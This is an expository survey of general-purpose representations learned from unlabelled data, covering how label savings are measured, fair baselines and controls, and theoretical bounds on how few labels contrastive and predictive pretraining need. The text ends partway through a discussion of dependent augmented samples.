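# General-purpose representations learned from unlabelled data, and how few labels they need

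## What a general-purpose representation is and how label savings are measured

Representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, called an encoder, learns to turn raw inputs such as images, recordings or text into vectors of numbers that make later predictions easy. Researchers call each vector a representation and its numbers features. An encoder can learn from unlabelled data, which is most useful where raw data is plentiful and labels are expensive.

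Brain imaging is such a case. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest called FOMO25. In one of its two tracks, research teams trained encoders on 60,529 unlabelled scans from 11,187 people, then adapted them to three tasks with very few labels: 21 labelled cases for detecting infarcts (tissue that has died for lack of blood), 23 for outlining a kind of tumour, and 200 for estimating age.

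The reasoning behind this set-up is that inputs differ in a limited number of underlying ways, called factors of variation. In a brain scan, these might include the patient's age, the position of the head, the make of the scanner and the presence of a lesion. If the features capture most of these factors, each new task should depend on only a few of them, so a handful of labelled examples should be enough to learn the relationship.

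Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave this argument its usual form. They assumed that some of the factors behind the inputs also explain most of the label, and that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of factors. They advised designers to "disentangle as many factors as possible", holding each factor in its own few coordinates, and to discard as little information as is practical. They preferred this to learning features that ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, because the designer of a general encoder rarely knows in advance what will be irrelevant. Head position, for example, is a nuisance when detecting tumours but essential when checking whether the patient lay straight. They offered this as a hypothesis, with some early contest results in its favour.

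To save labels, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, proposed discarding the effect of transformations such as shifts in position, so that a predictor has fewer distinct inputs to learn about. Discarding position works if the later tasks do not depend on it.

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* that a good representation should extract most of the information on the factors, "ideally in a way that enables easy learning", meaning learning from few samples. The qualifier "ideally" is needed because pretraining does not usually optimize for few-label learning. Hsu, Levine and Finn (2018), who wanted classifiers that learn from 1 to 50 labels per class, called the usual pretraining objectives "only a rough proxy for downstream performance" in *Unsupervised Learning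 via Meta-Learning*.

### Three claims that often run together

The argument contains three claims: the features contain the information a task needs, a simple predictor can extract it, and training that predictor takes few labels. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

The presence of information about the label is the easiest standard to satisfy. Processing an input cannot add such information, so by this standard the raw pixels are always at least as good as any features computed from them. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an intercepted message in cipher, which contains the enemy's plan but is of little use to a reader without the key.

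They also construct a case in which one representation holds all the information about the label but takes many more labelled examples to learn from than another that holds less. Each input is a string of *d* bits, and its label depends on whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw string. The other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors, which occur with probability α. A predictor that copies the noisy bit is right with probability 1 − α from the start and never improves. A predictor that uses the raw string needs somewhat more than *d* labelled examples, after which it can solve for the secret positions and make no errors.

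For real encoders, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split a predictor's error into four parts that add up to the total:

- approximation error, which remains because the architecture cannot do the task even with full supervision;
- usability error, which a simple predictor incurs even with unlimited labels, because the encoder learned without them;
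- probe generalization error, which comes from training that predictor on a limited number of labels;
- encoder generalization error, which comes from pretraining on a limited number of unlabelled inputs.

Usability error does not separate missing information from information in an awkward form, so it mixes the first two claims, but the decomposition isolates the third. Dubois and colleagues estimated the parts for 169 image encoders on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the full set of labels, SwAV beat MSN by 76% to 74%, but with three labels per class it lost by 37% to 63%. The two encoders also differ in architecture, so the reversal can't be attributed to their training methods alone, but it shows that a ranking made with all the labels can be badly wrong for someone who has few. Probe generalization was the largest source of error in the study's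 better recent encoders.

### How an encoder learns without labels

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses the input into a short vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the input from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so the limited space in the vector goes first to whatever contributes most to that difference. Bengio and colleagues note that a linear autoencoder learns essentially the same features as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a probability distribution for each input instead of a single point, and a penalty keeps these distributions close to a fixed, simple one. Many attempts at disentanglement strengthen or reshape that penalty.

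Contrastive learning dispenses with the copy. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the well-known method SimCLR, which makes two versions of each image by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network, the projector, turn each version into a vector *z*. For two versions *i* and *j* of one image, the loss in its common form is

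−log [ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*zᵢ*, *zₖ*)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, and the sum in the denominator brings in the other images in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions land close together and far from everything else. Users normally drop the projector afterwards and keep the features that come before it.

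Self-distillation also uses two versions of an image but needs no unrelated images to push away. In the method BYOL, a "student" network receives one version and learns to predict the output of a "teacher" network that receives the other. The networks could collapse by giving the same constant vector for every input, which would make the prediction perfect but the features worthless. BYOL avoids this by training only the student directly. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's, θ(teacher) ← ξ·θ(teacher) + (1 − ξ)·θ(student), with ξ just below 1. A later method, SimSiam, works without the slow average, and theoretical work since then suggests that the asymmetry between the two branches prevents collapse.

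Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. BERT does this with words, and masked autoencoders (MAE) do it with patches of an image. The user then replaces the part of the model that filled in the gaps with a predictor for the new task. Some models combine methods from different families. For example, DINOv2, one of the more successful image encoders, uses both masked prediction and self-distillation.

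### Frozen probes and fine-tuning

The finished encoder can be used in two ways, both of which already appear in the 2012 review. One is to freeze its weights and train a small predictor, called a probe, on its features. The most common probe is linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. A nearest-neighbour probe needs no training, since it gives a new input the majority label among the labelled examples with the most similar features. A small neural network can also serve as a probe and can pick up information that a linear one misses, though Balestriero and colleagues warn that it overfits more easily. The other way is fine-tuning, which uses the labelled examples to adjust the encoder's weights.

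Testing a frozen encoder and fine-tuning it measure different things. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) studied encoders for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They deliberately kept the encoders frozen, because fine-tuning mixes what pretraining produced with what the task's labels taught, so a gain can't be credited to pretraining alone. Fine-tuning measures how useful pretraining is as a starting point. In *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, Newell and Deng (2020) found on computer-rendered images that linear-probe scores, which come from frozen encoders, did not correlate with performance after fine-tuning. Anyone reporting label savings therefore has to specify whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned.

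### Reading savings off a label curve

A label curve plots accuracy on the downstream task against the number of labelled examples. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) argues that such curves should be a standard part of evaluation, in place of a score at one training size. The invented numbers below compare a linear probe on pretrained features with a network trained from scratch, on a task with two equally common classes.

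| Labelled examples | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on pretrained features (%) | 61 | 70 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 84 |
| Network from scratch (%) | 52 | 55 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 86 |

Reading vertically means comparing accuracies at a fixed number of labels. At 20 labels the pretrained features raise accuracy by 15 points, and at 320 labels they lower it by 2. Such crossings also happen in practice. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At 60 labels the features of a VAE gave the lowest loss (0.70, against 1.54 for raw pixels). At 31,936 labels they gave the highest (0.13, against 0.10).

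The horizontal reading compares how many labels each model needs to reach the same accuracy. In the invented table, the probe reaches 70% with 20 labels and the network trained from scratch needs 80, a saving of 60 labels or a factor of four. At 79% the factor is two, and at 86% there is no saving because the probe never reaches that accuracy. Newell and Deng define the utility of pretraining as U(*n*) = *n̂*/*n* − 1, where *n̂* is the number of labels with which training from scratch matches the pretrained model's accuracy at *n* labels. In the table, U(20) = 3 and U(80) = 1. They sketch three shapes the real curves might take: pretraining stays ahead however many labels there are, both models reach the same ceiling but the pretrained one needs fewer labels to reach it, or the baseline catches up before either has levelled off. The last was the most common in their experiments.

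Horizontal savings give the most striking figures. *Augment with Care* (2022), a study of contrastive learning on combinatorial problems, reports that probes trained on 100 labels matched or beat the best supervised baselines trained on 10,000. Such ratios need careful interpretation because a very small difference in accuracy becomes an enormous difference in labels where the baseline's curve is nearly flat. Whitney and colleagues recommend choosing the target beforehand, based on what the application needs. On MNIST, with a target loss of 0.1, features from a network pretrained on small photographs needed 3,395 labels and raw pixels needed 31,936. The VAE features had not reached the target when the labels ran out.

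The area under the label curve summarizes performance across the whole range of label counts in one number. A 2011 contest on unsupervised and transfer learning ranked its entries by this area, with 1 to 64 labelled examples on a logarithmic axis (Aiolli, *Transfer Learning by Kernel Meta-Learning*). *Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge* (Mesnil, Dauphin and colleagues, 2012) describes an entry that used learned features and a simple linear classifier. Its result was among those that Bengio and colleagues cited in support of their hypothesis.

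On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the label budget counts equally. If straight lines join the points of the invented table, the average height is 75.9% for the probe and 66.8% for the network trained from scratch, a lead of 9.1 points. On an ordinary axis, the stretch from 160 to 320 labels takes up more than half the width, and the lead falls to 4.7 points for the same two models. The area under a curve is therefore hard to interpret without its axis and end points, and it may not reveal that two curves cross. *Smooth Sailing* (2022), on choosing which examples to label, sensibly reports the number of labels saved as well as the area.

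All three readings depend on an accurate count of labels, including those used to choose between versions of a model as well as those used to train it. For the infarct task in FOMO25, the organizers held 80 labelled validation scans in addition to the 21 for training.

### What a fair test compares

The usual baseline is a network trained from scratch on the same labels. Munk and colleagues used two versions, one trained on the same out-of-domain cases as the contest entries and the other on cases from the same domain as the test scans. The second is much harder to beat. The baseline must also suit the task. On motor imagery, where the aim is to tell from EEG which movement a person is imagining, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that pretraining raised the average score of frozen encoders from 0.07 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small supervised network trained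 from scratch on the same recordings reached 0.41.

The obvious alternative to pretraining on unlabelled data is supervised pretraining on another labelled collection, if one exists. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) reports that SimCLR pretraining, which uses no labels, and supervised pretraining on ImageNet performed about equally well for detecting objects in photographs. Even when the two methods perform equally well, pretraining without labels has the advantage in fields that have no labelled collection like ImageNet.

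Neither baseline isolates what the pretrained weights add. That requires a random-weight control, in which the same kind of probe is trained on the same architecture with its weights left untrained. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares three brain-scan encoders of identical architecture: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans and one never trained. The control matters because an untrained network already transforms its input in ways that a probe can use. On one motor-imagery dataset, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that an encoder called REVE outscored another, EEG-DINO, by 0.18. Each had gained only about 0.05 from pretraining, and the gap was already there with random weights.

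The result of a random-network control depends on which random weights are drawn. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), two draws of the same encoder differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a small gain over a single draw means little. The measured gain also depends on the probe. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026), an encoder's lead over its untrained copies on one dataset was 4.3 points with a linear probe and 2.7 with a probe that also used the order of events in time. Results can also differ between tasks. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), pretrained weights helped on one clinical dataset but not on a second.

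Hand-made features, which specialists designed long before anyone pretrained an encoder, complete the list. For EEG these include the strength of the signal at each frequency and the correlations between electrodes. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built them into the random-weight control. Writing *s* for the test score, Z_P for the pretrained features, Z_0 for those of the untrained copy and H for the hand-made ones, they measured

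gain from pretraining = s(Z_P) − s(Z_0)

gain beyond hand-made features = s(H, Z_P) − s(H, Z_0)

Both probes in each pair had the same labelled recordings, test subjects and search over settings. Averaged over five families of tasks, the gain from pretraining was 0.070, and it dropped to 0.002 once both probes also had the hand-made features. These probes could therefore get little from the pretrained features beyond what the hand-made ones provided, although the pretrained features may still contain something new. For someone with an EEG task and few labels, the hand-made features would have supplied most of the benefit without any pretraining.

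## Proofs that a good representation reduces the number of labels needed

It is easy to prove that a probe needs few labels if its input features are already good. It is harder to prove that training without labels produces such features, and all proofs of this assume some relationship between the unlabelled data and the later task.

### What each feature costs in labels

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of *k* features plus random noise, *y* = *w*·*z* + *ε*, where the noise has variance σ². Least squares finds the weights *ŵ* that fit *n* labelled examples with the smallest squared error. A predictor with the true weights *w* would still have an average squared error of σ² on new inputs, because it cannot predict the noise. The excess error is the amount by which the average squared error of *ŵ* exceeds σ² because *ŵ* differs from *w*.

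To find its size, put the *n* feature vectors in the rows of a matrix *Z*. The least-squares solution is

*ŵ* = (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*y* = *w* + (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*ε*

so the fitted weights differ from the true ones only because of the noise, and their errors have covariance σ²(*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹. If the features have mean zero and covariance Σ, the average squared error this causes on a new input is σ² · trace[(*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹Σ]. With many examples *Z*ᵀ*Z* is close to *n*Σ, the two covariances cancel, and the trace of what remains is *k*/*n*:

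excess error ≈ σ²*k*/*n*

Each feature therefore adds σ²/*n* to the error, whether or not the task depends on it. (The approximation needs *n* to be well above *k*. With fewer labels than features, least squares cannot determine the weights at all.)

If an encoder turns an image's 10,000 raw pixel values into 100 features, and the label is linear in both, then an excess error of 0.1σ² requires *k*/*n* = 0.1, or 100,000 labels for the raw pixels and 1,000 for the features. If a task uses only a few of the features, a predictor that searches for them may need even fewer labels. Researchers have tested this on synthetic images.

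Real features usually lose something. If the lost information adds a fixed error of 0.05σ², the excess error of the probe becomes 0.05σ² + 100σ²/*n*, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on the target:

| Target excess error | Labels needed with raw pixels | With 100 features that lose nothing | With 100 features that lose 0.05σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ² | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.06σ² | 167,000 | 1,670 | 10,000 |
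| 0.051σ² | 196,000 | 1,960 | 100,000 |
| 0.05σ² | 200,000 | 2,000 | never reached |

With the lossy features, the saving falls from a factor of 50 to 17 and then to 2. Raw pixels match them when 10,000/*n* = 0.05 + 100/*n*, at *n* = 198,000, and do better beyond that. This is why the gains from pretraining tend to shrink as labels accumulate. More labels reduce the error from estimating the weights, where a short representation has its advantage, but they can't restore information that a frozen encoder has discarded. The crossing label curves that Whitney and colleagues found on MNIST fit this pattern.

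### When the features have to come from unlabelled data

The calculation treats the 100 features as a gift. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, added the cost of learning them. In one of their examples, *r* hidden factors *z* generate an input of *d* measurements, *x* = *Bz* + noise, and the label is a weighted sum of the same factors. The learner estimates *B* from *m* unlabelled inputs and then fits the weights from *n* labelled ones. The excess error is at most of the order of

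*d*/*m* + *r*/*n*

compared with *d*/*n* for ordinary regression on the raw measurements. With *d* = 10,000, *r* = 100 and ten million unlabelled inputs, the first term is 0.001, so almost the whole cost in labels comes from the 100 factors. (These figures leave out constants, which grow quickly if the factors are faint or very strong.)

Their general theorem has the same structure. If C_Φ measures the complexity of the family of possible encoders and C_Ψ that of the predictors on top, the excess error with *m* unlabelled and *n* labelled examples is at most about √(C_Φ/*m*) + √(C_Ψ/*n*). The usual bound for supervised learning, which must learn both encoder and predictor from the labelled examples, is √(C_Φ∘Ψ/*n*), where C_Φ∘Ψ is their combined complexity. Pretraining shifts the harder part, learning the encoder, to the unlabelled data, which is easier to get. This compares two upper bounds,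 so it doesn't prove that supervised learning must do worse.

The theorem depends on what Ge and colleagues call an "informative" condition, which requires any model that matches the distribution of the unlabelled inputs to also get the relation between inputs and hidden factors right, up to changes such as a rotation that the later predictor can undo. The condition fails, for example, when *x* is pure Gaussian noise with independent coordinates and the useful representation is *z* = *Ax* for some unknown matrix *A*. The inputs have the same distribution whatever *A* is, so no number of them helps. Ge and colleagues prove that the condition holds for factor models and well-separated Gaussian clusters, and that a weaker version holds for a model of contrastive learning. The condition does not specify which properties of photographs or sentences would make unlabelled examples informative about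 later labels.

### Related pairs that share a class

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which contrastive learning helps a linear classifier on a task that nobody had in mind when the representation was learned.

They suppose that the inputs come from a set of latent classes, such as "dog" or "tree", which the learner never sees. To form a related pair, pick a class at random and take two inputs *x* and *x*⁺ from it independently. To form an unrelated input *x*⁻, pick a class afresh, with the same probabilities, and take one input from that. The encoder *f* then minimises

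L_un(*f*) = average of ℓ( *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) − *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻) )

where ℓ(*v*) = max(0, 1 − *v*) is the hinge loss, which is zero once the related input scores at least 1 higher than the unrelated one. (The logistic loss also works and gives essentially the SimCLR loss with a single unrelated image.)

The later task is to tell two of the same latent classes apart, and the classifier is about as simple as one can be. It averages the features of each class to get μ₁ and μ₂, then assigns a new input to the class whose average has the larger inner product with the input's features. Let L_sup be the loss of this mean classifier, averaged over pairs of different classes. Let τ be the probability that two classes picked at random are the same one (it has nothing to do with the τ in the SimCLR formula). If *f̂* is the encoder with the lowest loss on *M* training triples, then with high probability,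 for every encoder *f* in the family,

L_sup(*f̂*) ≤ (L_un(*f*) − τ)/(1 − τ) + G/(1 − τ)

The estimation term *G* accounts for training on *M* triples instead of all possible ones. It goes to zero as *M* grows, but more slowly for more flexible families of encoders.

The core of the proof is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function such as ℓ, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Fix *x* and the two classes, and average over the choice of *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. The contrastive loss is then at least ℓ(*f*(*x*)·(μ₁ − μ₂)), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages. With probability 1 − τ the two classes differ, and this expression is exactly the loss of the mean classifier. With probability τ they coincide, μ₁ − μ₂ is zero, and ℓ(0) = 1. So

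L_un(*f*) ≥ (1 − τ) L_sup(*f*) + τ

and rearranging gives the main part of the bound. The estimation term comes from a standard argument that an encoder with the lowest loss on many triples has nearly the lowest loss overall. In plain terms, contrastive training uses one random member of each class as a stand-in for the class average, and a classifier that uses the real averages can only do better.

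With ten equally frequent classes, τ = 0.1. If training reduces the contrastive loss to 0.28 and *M* is large enough to ignore *G*, the mean classifier's loss is at most (0.28 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.2. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the classifier errs on at most 20% of inputs, averaged over the 45 pairs of classes. At a contrastive loss of 0.55, the limit rises to 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

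The number of labels does not appear in this theorem. Pretraining saves labels because it leaves only a few averages to estimate.

However, a low contrastive loss may be unattainable even when good features exist. An encoder might separate the ten classes perfectly, with zero loss whenever *x*⁻ comes from a different class, but spread each class so widely that the loss averages 4 when all three inputs share a class. The contrastive loss is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the theorem guarantees only that the classifier's loss is at most 0.33, although its true loss is zero. Minimising the contrastive loss can even lead to a worse encoder. Arora and colleagues construct a two-class case in which sending every input to the same point gives a loss of 1, which is lower than the loss of the encoder that separates the classes, because that loss grows with the square of the spread within each class. A refined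 version of their bound therefore includes a penalty for this spread. The penalty grows with the number of unrelated inputs per pair, since more of them will share the pair's class by chance. In their experiments, adding more unrelated inputs stopped helping after a point.

The theorem assumes that the members of a related pair are independent once the class is known, and that the later tasks use the same latent classes. The main experiments did not test the first assumption, because the researchers drew related pairs using class labels, which made it true. The labels came from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a set of sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with the article as the class. With averages computed from five labelled examples per class, the mean classifier was 90.6% accurate on the average pair of CIFAR-100 classes. On the full 100-way problem, which the theorem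 does not cover, its accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 67.3% for features from an encoder trained with all the labels. Most people who want a general-purpose representation have a much harder task in mind than telling apart an average pair of classes.

They also ran one test without engineered pairs. The proof suggests that replacing *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ with averages over blocks of related inputs should tighten the inequality. On film reviews, enlarging the blocks from 2 sentences to 10 raised the accuracy of a later sentiment classifier from 89.2% to 89.7%. An earlier method that treated all the sentences in a block as separate pairs peaked at 87.7%. These results support the reasoning behind the bound, though sentences from one review are surely not independent given its class.

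### Predicting one part of an input from another

Masked prediction and similar methods use no unrelated inputs, and Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, gave them a separate explanation. Split each input into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and train the encoder to predict *X*₂ from *X*₁. With squared error and unlimited data, the best prediction ψ(*x*₁) is the average of *X*₂ among inputs whose first part is *x*₁. Now assume that once the label *Y* is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Then

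ψ(*x*₁) = Σ_y P(*Y* = *y* | *x*₁) · E[*X*₂ | *Y* = *y*]

The prediction is a mixture of fixed vectors, one for each class, and the mixing weights are the class probabilities that a classifier wants.

One illustration uses pictures of deserts, forests and seas. The encoder is given each picture in grey and predicts its colour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average red, green and blue values are (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) for deserts, (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for forests and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for seas. If the encoder predicts (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) for a grey picture, the only mixture that gives this colour is half desert and half forest. Recovering these probabilities means solving three linear equations, which a linear probe can learn to do. To predict the colour well, the encoder had to infer how likely each type of landscape was, even though it was never given the words "desert" or "forest".

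This requires the classes' average vectors to be linearly independent. If two kinds of forest had the same average colour, for example, predicting colour would not separate them. When the conditions hold, the probe's excess error is about σ²*k*/*n*, up to logarithmic factors, where *k* is now the number of classes. This is the same least-squares formula as before, with three classes in place of the 10,000 pixels.

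Lee and colleagues themselves call exact independence given the label "rarely satisfied in practice". Knowing that a picture shows a building does not make its left half irrelevant to its right half, since the two share an architectural style and the same light. Their main theorem therefore allows extra hidden variables, such as style, and some leftover dependence. If *X*₂ has *d*₂ coordinates, the bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

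σ²*d*₂/*n* + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β²

where ε_CI measures the dependence that remains after conditioning on the label and hidden variables, ε_pre measures how far pretraining fell short of the best prediction, and β is larger when *X*₂ is more informative about them. Keeping only the main directions of the learned features replaces *d*₂ with the number of combinations of label and hidden variable. Every extra distinction that the hidden variables have to make, such as ten architectural styles for each type of building, therefore raises the number of labels needed.

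More labels reduce only the first term. The other two form a fixed error, like the 0.05σ² in the worked example, which arises when the parts of the input share something besides the label or when pretraining was incomplete. The researchers suggest that once labels are plentiful, fine-tuning the encoder may be needed to remove this error.

They checked the shape of the bound on simulated data by mixing chosen amounts of *X*₁ into *X*₂, and the error grew linearly with the number of classes and with the measured dependence. They also cut the faces out of American school yearbook portraits and trained an encoder to fill them in from the surrounding rim. A linear probe on the encoder's features then estimated the year of each photograph, between 1905 and 2013. With limited labels, the probe did better than a standard image network trained from scratch on the same rims. This confirms the conclusion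 on real photographs, but nobody measured how nearly independent the face and the rim were given the year. The assumption fits text more naturally. In topic models, a standard simplified account of documents, the two halves of a document are independent given its mix of topics, so by the theorem the number of labels needed is proportional to the number of topics.

### Chains of augmented images

Neither kind of independence is believable for the usual contrastive methods for images. Two crops of one photograph share far more than a class, such as the same dog on the same sofa, and they become independent only once the original photograph is known. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) replaced independence with a condition on how augmentations connect different photographs in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*.

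They define a graph whose points are all the augmented images that could occur. The edge between *x* and *x*′ has weight *w*(*x*, *x*′), the probability that two random augmentations of a random photograph produce *x* and *x*′. Two very different French bulldogs may have no augmentation in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them if each is similar enough to the next to share one. Chains from a bulldog to a cat should be rare.

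A classical way to find clusters in a graph is to take the leading eigenvectors of its normalised matrix of weights, *Ā*(*x*, *x*′) = *w*(*x*, *x*′)/√(*w*(*x*)*w*(*x*′)), where *w*(*x*) is the total weight at *x*. The matrix for all possible images is far too large to write down. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a contrastive loss does the same job:

L(*f*) = −2 · average of *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁺) + average of (*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻))²

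Here *x* and *x*⁺ are augmentations of one photograph, and *x*⁻ is an augmentation of an independently chosen one. Let *F* be the matrix with *k* columns that minimises the squared difference between *Ā* and *FF*ᵀ, and let its row for image *x* be √*w*(*x*) · *f*(*x*). Expanding the square gives a constant and two other terms, −2 Σ *w*(*x*, *x*′) *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′) and Σ *w*(*x*)*w*(*x*′)(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′))². These two terms are the loss, because *w*(*x*, *x*′) is the probability of drawing that related pair and *w*(*x*) is the probability of drawing that image. Minimising the loss therefore factorises the graph, and the features match its *k* leading eigenvectors up to rescaling and rotation, which do not affect what a linear probe can do.

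A toy example has only four augmented images, two of cats and two of dogs. Every cat photograph yields either cat image with equal probability, and likewise for dogs. The matrix *Ā* then has ½ in every within-class entry and 0 elsewhere. With *k* = 2, the loss is lowest when both cat images have features (√2, 0) and both dog images have features (0, √2), or some rotation of these. One labelled cat and one labelled dog are then enough to classify all four images.

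For realistic graphs, the result depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible guess at a photograph's label from one augmentation of it, so it is small when augmentations rarely cross between classes. The second, ρ, is the largest fraction of any part's edge weight that leads out of that part when the graph is divided into *k*/2 parts as cleanly as possible, so it is large when the graph is hard to split. If *k* is at least twice the number of classes, the error of the best linear probe is at most α/ρ², up to constants and logarithms.

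The proof treats the correct labels as a vector over the graph. Because few edges join different classes, this vector has the same value at both ends of most edges. Such a vector lies almost entirely in the span of the leading eigenvectors. The features contain these eigenvectors, so some weighted sum of the features comes close to the labels.

The formula also shows why the strength of augmentation matters. With α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the ratio α/ρ² is 0.01. Much gentler augmentations might halve α but cut ρ to 0.01, because each photograph connects to fewer others, and the ratio would rise to 0.5. Augmentations that are too strong make cats and dogs look alike, which raises α.

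The clusters do not have to match the classes of the later task. If every dog breed forms its own cluster, the probe can still merge the breeds into one class to tell dogs from cats, provided that the representation has more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters. Training the probe on *n* labels adds a term proportional to √(*k*/*n*) to the error. This term does not depend on how complicated the encoder is, which is why fewer labels are needed.

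The result depends on α being small and ρ being much larger, and on the assumption that the network can represent the ideal features. HaoChen and colleagues argue that both conditions are realistic for photographs. Encoders trained with their loss matched or beat several strong methods on standard image benchmarks, which shows that the loss is useful but does not measure α or ρ. Measuring them directly on an ordinary dataset is hopeless, because two photographs almost never share an augmentation and the observed graph therefore has almost no edges. The theory relies on the network to generalise between photographs that the observed graph leaves unconnected.

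### Methods that use only related pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, studied a simplified relative of BYOL and SimSiam with linear networks. In their model, each direction of the input has a natural variance of 1, and augmentation adds noise of variance *s*² to only some directions. They proved that weight decay, a routine penalty that shrinks the weights during training, determines which directions the network keeps. When the decay rate η is below ¼, training discards directions for which *s*² exceeds 1/(4η) − 1. This threshold is 1.5 at η = 0.1 and 0.25 at η = 0.2.

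If *r* of the *d* directions survive and the label depends only on those, the least-squares formula gives an excess error of σ²*r*/*n* instead of σ²*d*/*n*. The second condition is essential, because the representation loses any information about the label that was in the discarded directions. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay left fewer active directions, and that both too little and too much decay hurt later accuracy. That agrees with the mechanism, but they proved the theorem only for Gaussian data and linear networks.

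These accounts use different methods but make a similar assumption about later tasks. Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero (2022), in *On Minimal Variations for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, state it as the general principle that the functions people will want to predict change little where inputs are common and mostly change where inputs are rare. The boundary between cats and dogs, for example, should fall where there are few images. On this view, an encoder should supply a set of different functions that vary as little as possible over the data, and augmentation is a way of measuring that variation. Their test used two crescent-shaped clouds of points, each cut in half to make four classes. With three training methods based on the principle, a linear probe reached 95% to 97% accuracy. The example was chosen to suit the principle, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether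 real tasks behave this way.

### Faster rates and reused images

The label term in HaoChen and colleagues' bound shrinks like 1/√*n*, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, obtained a rate of 1/*n*, for which ten times as many are enough. The expected error is at most

*C*/*n* + R_DA

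where R_DA is proportional to the weight of the augmentation edges that join points with different labels, much like α.

The method scores all the unlabelled points at once by fitting the known labels while penalising scores that differ across strong edges of the augmentation graph. The proof shows that removing the label from a labelled point would change the score there by an amount at most proportional to 1/*n*, so the scores at unlabelled points must be nearly as good as those at labelled ones. Johnson and Zhang proved this rate for learning on general graphs in 2007, and Oberman's contribution is to apply it to augmentation.

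The fast rate requires balanced components. If the graph splits into *q* components, and all the points in each share a label, the smallest component must still contain a fair share of the points. A component with 1% of the data receives on average one in every hundred random labels, and until it gets one, the labels of its points can only be guessed. Without balance, the rate slows towards √(*q*/*n*). The guarantee also applies only to the given pool of unlabelled points, not to new ones.

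Oberman tested the theory on an artificial graph with 6,000 points in ten equal classes, where balance holds by design. The effect of removing one label shrank in proportion to 1/*n*, as predicted. The R_DA term put a floor under the squared loss that the method minimises, but the share of misclassified points kept falling as labels were added. So the bound overstates the effect of R_DA on misclassification in at least this case.

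In an illustration on real data, CIFAR-10, a probe on frozen features from a SimCLR-style encoder reached the encoder's reported accuracy of 90.1% with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels, or 4%. That accuracy is the ceiling for these features, not the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. The result shows that the probe barely improves beyond 2,000 labels, as expected when a frozen representation has few useful directions and a fixed error. An ordinary linear probe reached the ceiling as quickly as the graph method did. Oberman presents the result as descriptive, and it does not test the balance of the components or the 1/*n* rate.

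Proofs usually treat the unlabelled training pairs as independent, but in practice people augment each image many times and pool the results. In *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026) ask whether this reuse does harm. They compare two ways of using *m* images and *L* augmentations. One splits the images into *L* groups and applies a single augmentation to each group, which keeps the examples independent. The other applies every augmentation to every image. Both are used to find the directions in feature space that augmentation leaves almost unchanged.

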